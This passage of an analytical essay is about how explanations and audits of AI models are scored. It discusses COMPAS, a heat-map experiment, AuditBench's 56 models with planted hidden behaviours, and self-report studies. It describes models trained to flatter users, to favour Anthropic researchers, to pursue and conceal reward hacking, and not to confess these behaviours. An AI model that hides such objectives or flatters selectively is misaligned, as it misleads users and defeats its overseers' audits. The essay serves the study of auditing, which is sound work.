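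Rudin gives a case where this mattered. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again after their release. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's predictions. That model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history.

Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Because of that correlation, a model that uses race can closely imitate one that doesn't. Rudin would like researchers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

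Rudin goes further and argues against relying on approximate explanations when the stakes are high. An explanation that agrees with a model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and if people can't tell when it is wrong, they can't trust it or the model. If the agreement were perfect, they could use the explanation and discard the model. Rudin recommends using models that people can read instead. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

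Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features, where simple models often do as well as complicated ones. A few readable rules can't replace a model that translates and writes programs, so people who use language models must either accept approximate descriptions or have none.

The COMPAS dispute also suggests that outputs can answer some questions about mechanism. Someone able to run the system on pairs of records that differed only in race could see whether the prediction changed. An explanation that uses race and one that doesn't may make the same predictions for nearly everyone in the ordinary data, but their predictions differ on these edited records. High fidelity on edited inputs is therefore better evidence about a mechanism than high fidelity on ordinary ones. It still can't distinguish the two subtraction rules, because they give the same answer on every input.

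A summary may be enough for prediction as long as the correlations behind it hold. If COMPAS doesn't use race, and a court began to see people whose criminal histories had a different relationship to race, the summary would start to fail even though COMPAS had not changed.

A recent experiment shows a similar gap in people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how an AI would classify curves. Each curve was a random wiggle with a peak or a valley added at a random position. The AI put curves with an added peak in one class and those with an added valley in the other. A heat map showed which part of the curve the AI had supposedly used. The researchers set the classification rule themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew what a correct description would be.

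Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it. Afterwards they described in their own words what pattern the AI used. Baer and colleagues varied how much of the highlighted area covered the true feature:

| Overlap with the true feature | Participants | Average accuracy | Named the correct pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
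| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. In the group with fully correct heat maps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. Only 12 of them named the right pattern, while nine named a wrong one and two named none.

These numbers are small, and Baer and colleagues treat this part of the analysis as exploratory. Two people coded the descriptions and initially agreed on 86.5 per cent of them. Patterns in abstract curves are hard to put into words, so some of the nine may have used the right pattern and described it badly. Even so, good predictions were weak evidence that a participant had written down the right pattern.

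The experiment gives more reason to distrust the people who write descriptions than to distrust scoring the descriptions. The accuracy figure measured the participants' own predictions, and nobody tested the patterns they wrote down by following them. Another person following a wrong pattern such as "the AI looks at the overall trend" would probably have scored much worse than 80 per cent. The models that Liu and colleagues tested had the same problem, since their stated rules often disagreed with their own correct answers. In both cases the remedy is to follow the stated rule and score the results, ignoring how well the rule's author predicts.

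Conversely, in the group with 85 per cent overlap, 9 of the 17 people who named the right pattern predicted fewer than 16 curves correctly. They may have found the rule hard to apply when the highlighting was slightly off. The coders may also have been generous, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct.

### Planted behaviours and their answer keys

Baer and colleagues could mark descriptions right or wrong because they had written the AI's rule. Nobody has such an answer key for an ordinary language model. To test auditing methods, researchers create one by training a behaviour into a model, then ask auditors to find that behaviour.

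The answer key then records what the trainers intended, but the model may have learned something broader, narrower or weaker. Baer and colleagues note a similar criticism of tests for explanation methods. For these tests, researchers build artificial data in which only certain features separate the classes, and assume that any accurate model must use those features. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this, and critics object that a fixed answer doesn't depend on the actual model.

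In an early example of such an audit, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue *reward hacking* and to conceal this objective. Reward hacking means getting high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. The planted objective served as the answer key. Four teams of human auditors were not told the objective, and three of them detected it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

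People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, and one model with one objective is a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models for an automated auditor to investigate. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. These behaviours include agreeing with users even when they are wrong, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic while behaving normally with everyone else.

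They planted each behaviour by training some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations that had supposedly revealed it. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using one of two methods. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two methods of further training, this gave 56 models.

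The key for each model is a written description of its behaviour. To check the keys against what the models do, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios for each model designed to bring out the behaviour, and a language model scored how strongly each response showed it. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

This check rules out training that had no effect, but it is less informative about the limits of a behaviour, because the scenarios were all ones where the behaviour should appear. For example, a model that had learned to praise everyone would pass a test where every user was an Anthropic researcher. An error match rate reported without a false error rate has the same limitation.

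Some evidence suggests that the limits held. The demonstrations included borderline cases in which the behaviour should not appear. In one audit, the automated auditor tried users from different AI companies and found that only the Anthropic researchers received special treatment.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each target model, sometimes with extra tools, and then submitted up to ten predictions about the planted behaviour. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether any prediction captured the behaviour in the key. The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which generates many text openings for the target model to continue.

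The judge never sees the target model's answers, so the success rate measures agreement with the key and reflects the model only to the extent that the key does. False reports do not lower the rate, because one correct prediction out of ten is enough to count as a success.

One tool produced false leads. It altered the target model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have. A success rate is an easy way to compare tools, which was the study's purpose, but a rate of 58 per cent doesn't show how many of the reported faults were real.

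### When the key and the model disagree

Some models in the first version of *AuditBench* had an unplanned fault. After finishing their own reply, they went on to write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this when they searched 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours that weren't in the keys. It happened in 2,240 of the transcripts, about 20 per cent, and all but five of those came from models that had received the same type of training against confessing.

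The cause was a bug in the data for that training. On average, 11.2 per cent of the training pairs had a user's message where the model's reply should have been, so the models learned to write user messages. The most affected model, which was meant to become more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, wrote them in about two-thirds of its responses in a targeted test.

An auditor that reported this would have been right about the model, but the judge would have marked it wrong because the answer key was about enthusiasm. The auditor's instructions excluded formatting faults, so it had some reason not to report the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments, so the published success rates come from models without this fault.

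Smaller mismatches remain. Llama already had habits before any behaviour was planted, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor may find a genuine problem among them, which makes it harder to decide who has won. They also checked three of the retrained models for side effects and found, for example, that the models sometimes invented facts about themselves. An auditor who correctly reported either kind of behaviour would still fail unless they also found the planted one.

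A false report can also count as a success. Suppose that the training meant to produce praise for Anthropic researchers had instead produced praise for everyone. An evaluator tests the model in 100 conversations, half of them with Anthropic researchers, and it praises the user's work in all 100. Two auditors submit reports:

| Report | Fidelity in the 100 conversations | Agrees with the key |
|---|---|---|
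| "It gives everyone only positive feedback" | 100% | No |
| "It gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats others normally" | 50% | Yes |

The judge would probably reject the first report for being too broad and accept the second.

An auditor could arrive at the second report without observing the behaviour, because a model can reproduce parts of its training data. When Sheshadri and colleagues had a model generate the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The text-continuation tool worked best on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time when those models had also been given one of the two kinds of training against confessing. If such a tool recovers the trainers' description, the report will match the answer key even if the training failed to produce the behaviour. The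 models in *AuditBench* did show the planted behaviours, so such a report would usually be right, but an auditor of an ordinary model can't assume that it behaves as its training data describes.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between the intended behaviour and the learned one. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and chose the option with the higher weighted total. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

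The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The trained-in and estimated weights correlated at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked well but not perfectly. Part of the shortfall is probably estimation error, since 50 choices are not many for estimating five weights.

Next, the models had to state how heavily they weighted each attribute, without seeing any of their choices. Plunkett and colleagues compared these reports with the estimated weights, so the target was the models' own behaviour. The correlations were 0.54 and 0.50. Without the training, the same models' reports hardly correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so ordinary assumptions about what people like can't explain the result.

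Using the trained-in weights as the key could have produced very different scores. Suppose Macbeth's trained-in weight for ceiling height is −60, but the model has kept some of the usual preference for high ceilings and behaves as if the weight were −10. An accurate report of −10 would then miss the key by 50, and an inaccurate report of −60 would match it exactly. Even if all of GPT-4o's reports had matched its estimated weights perfectly, their correlation with the trained-in weights would have been only 0.84.

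As with gold accuracy and fidelity, the scores constrain each other. If the trained-in and estimated weights have correlation r, and the reports have correlation q with the estimated weights, then the correlation of the reports with the trained-in weights must lie between

rq − √((1 − r²)(1 − q²)) and rq + √((1 − r²)(1 − q²))

For GPT-4o, the two published correlations are r = 0.84 and q = 0.54. Given these values, the reports' correlation with the key could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.91, so we can't tell whether the reports would look worthless or excellent when scored against the key.

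Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report more accurately, this time using the trained-in weights as the correct answers. They acknowledge that using the learned weights would have made the reports more accurate. But the differences between the two probably reflect common-sense preferences, such as liking larger flats, and a model could have learned to report those differences by guessing what most people like. They used the trained-in weights to prevent this. They still tested the reports against the estimated weights, using characters left out of this second round of training, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

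In a final experiment, Plunkett and colleagues had the models choose on behalf of 100 new characters whose preferences had not been trained into them, so there was no answer key. The researchers again estimated the weights from the models' choices. After the models were trained to report their weights, the correlation between reported and estimated weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

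Testing a model's untrained preferences is closer to an auditor's usual situation, because the behaviour is whatever the model already does. However, a model could report these preferences fairly well by using common sense to guess what is typical. The estimated weights also summarise the model's choices, and a regression will produce five weights even if the model decides in some other way. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect to produce their reports.

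Auditing benchmarks could test reports against behaviour in a similar way. The *AuditBench* pipeline already turns a written description of a behaviour into scenarios that should distinguish the trained model from the original Llama. An evaluator could give the pipeline the auditor's report instead of the key, and add scenarios where the behaviour should be absent if the report is right. A true report of an unplanned change would then pass, and a false report would fail even if it matched the key.

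Testing every report would require about 5.8 million scenarios for the trained models alone. The study covered 56 models, 13 sets of tools and 16 runs of each combination, with ten predictions per run and 50 scenarios per prediction. Testing a random sample of the reports would be enough to estimate how often the key and the model disagree.

### Choosing a target for each purpose

The table shows which target suits each purpose. For an audit, the specification may be a set of gold labels, or a written standard if no single answer is correct.

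| Purpose | Target | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a prompt | Gold labels, with the model that will use the prompt as executor | The prompt may score well by offsetting that model's faults, and then describes neither the task nor the model's usual behaviour |
| Explaining a dataset | The dataset's own labels, on items the describer has not seen | An executor that already knows the task can score well whatever the description contains |
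| Predicting a model in deployment | The model's answers to inputs from actual use | Easy items can hide the mistakes, and the score may not hold when the inputs change |
| Finding faults | The model's answers, with a specification to identify which of them are mistakes | An incomplete or wrong specification hides real faults and creates false ones, as an answer key based on the trainers' intentions can |
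| Explaining a mechanism | The model's answers to ordinary and edited inputs, together with evidence from inside the model | Different mechanisms can produce the same answers |
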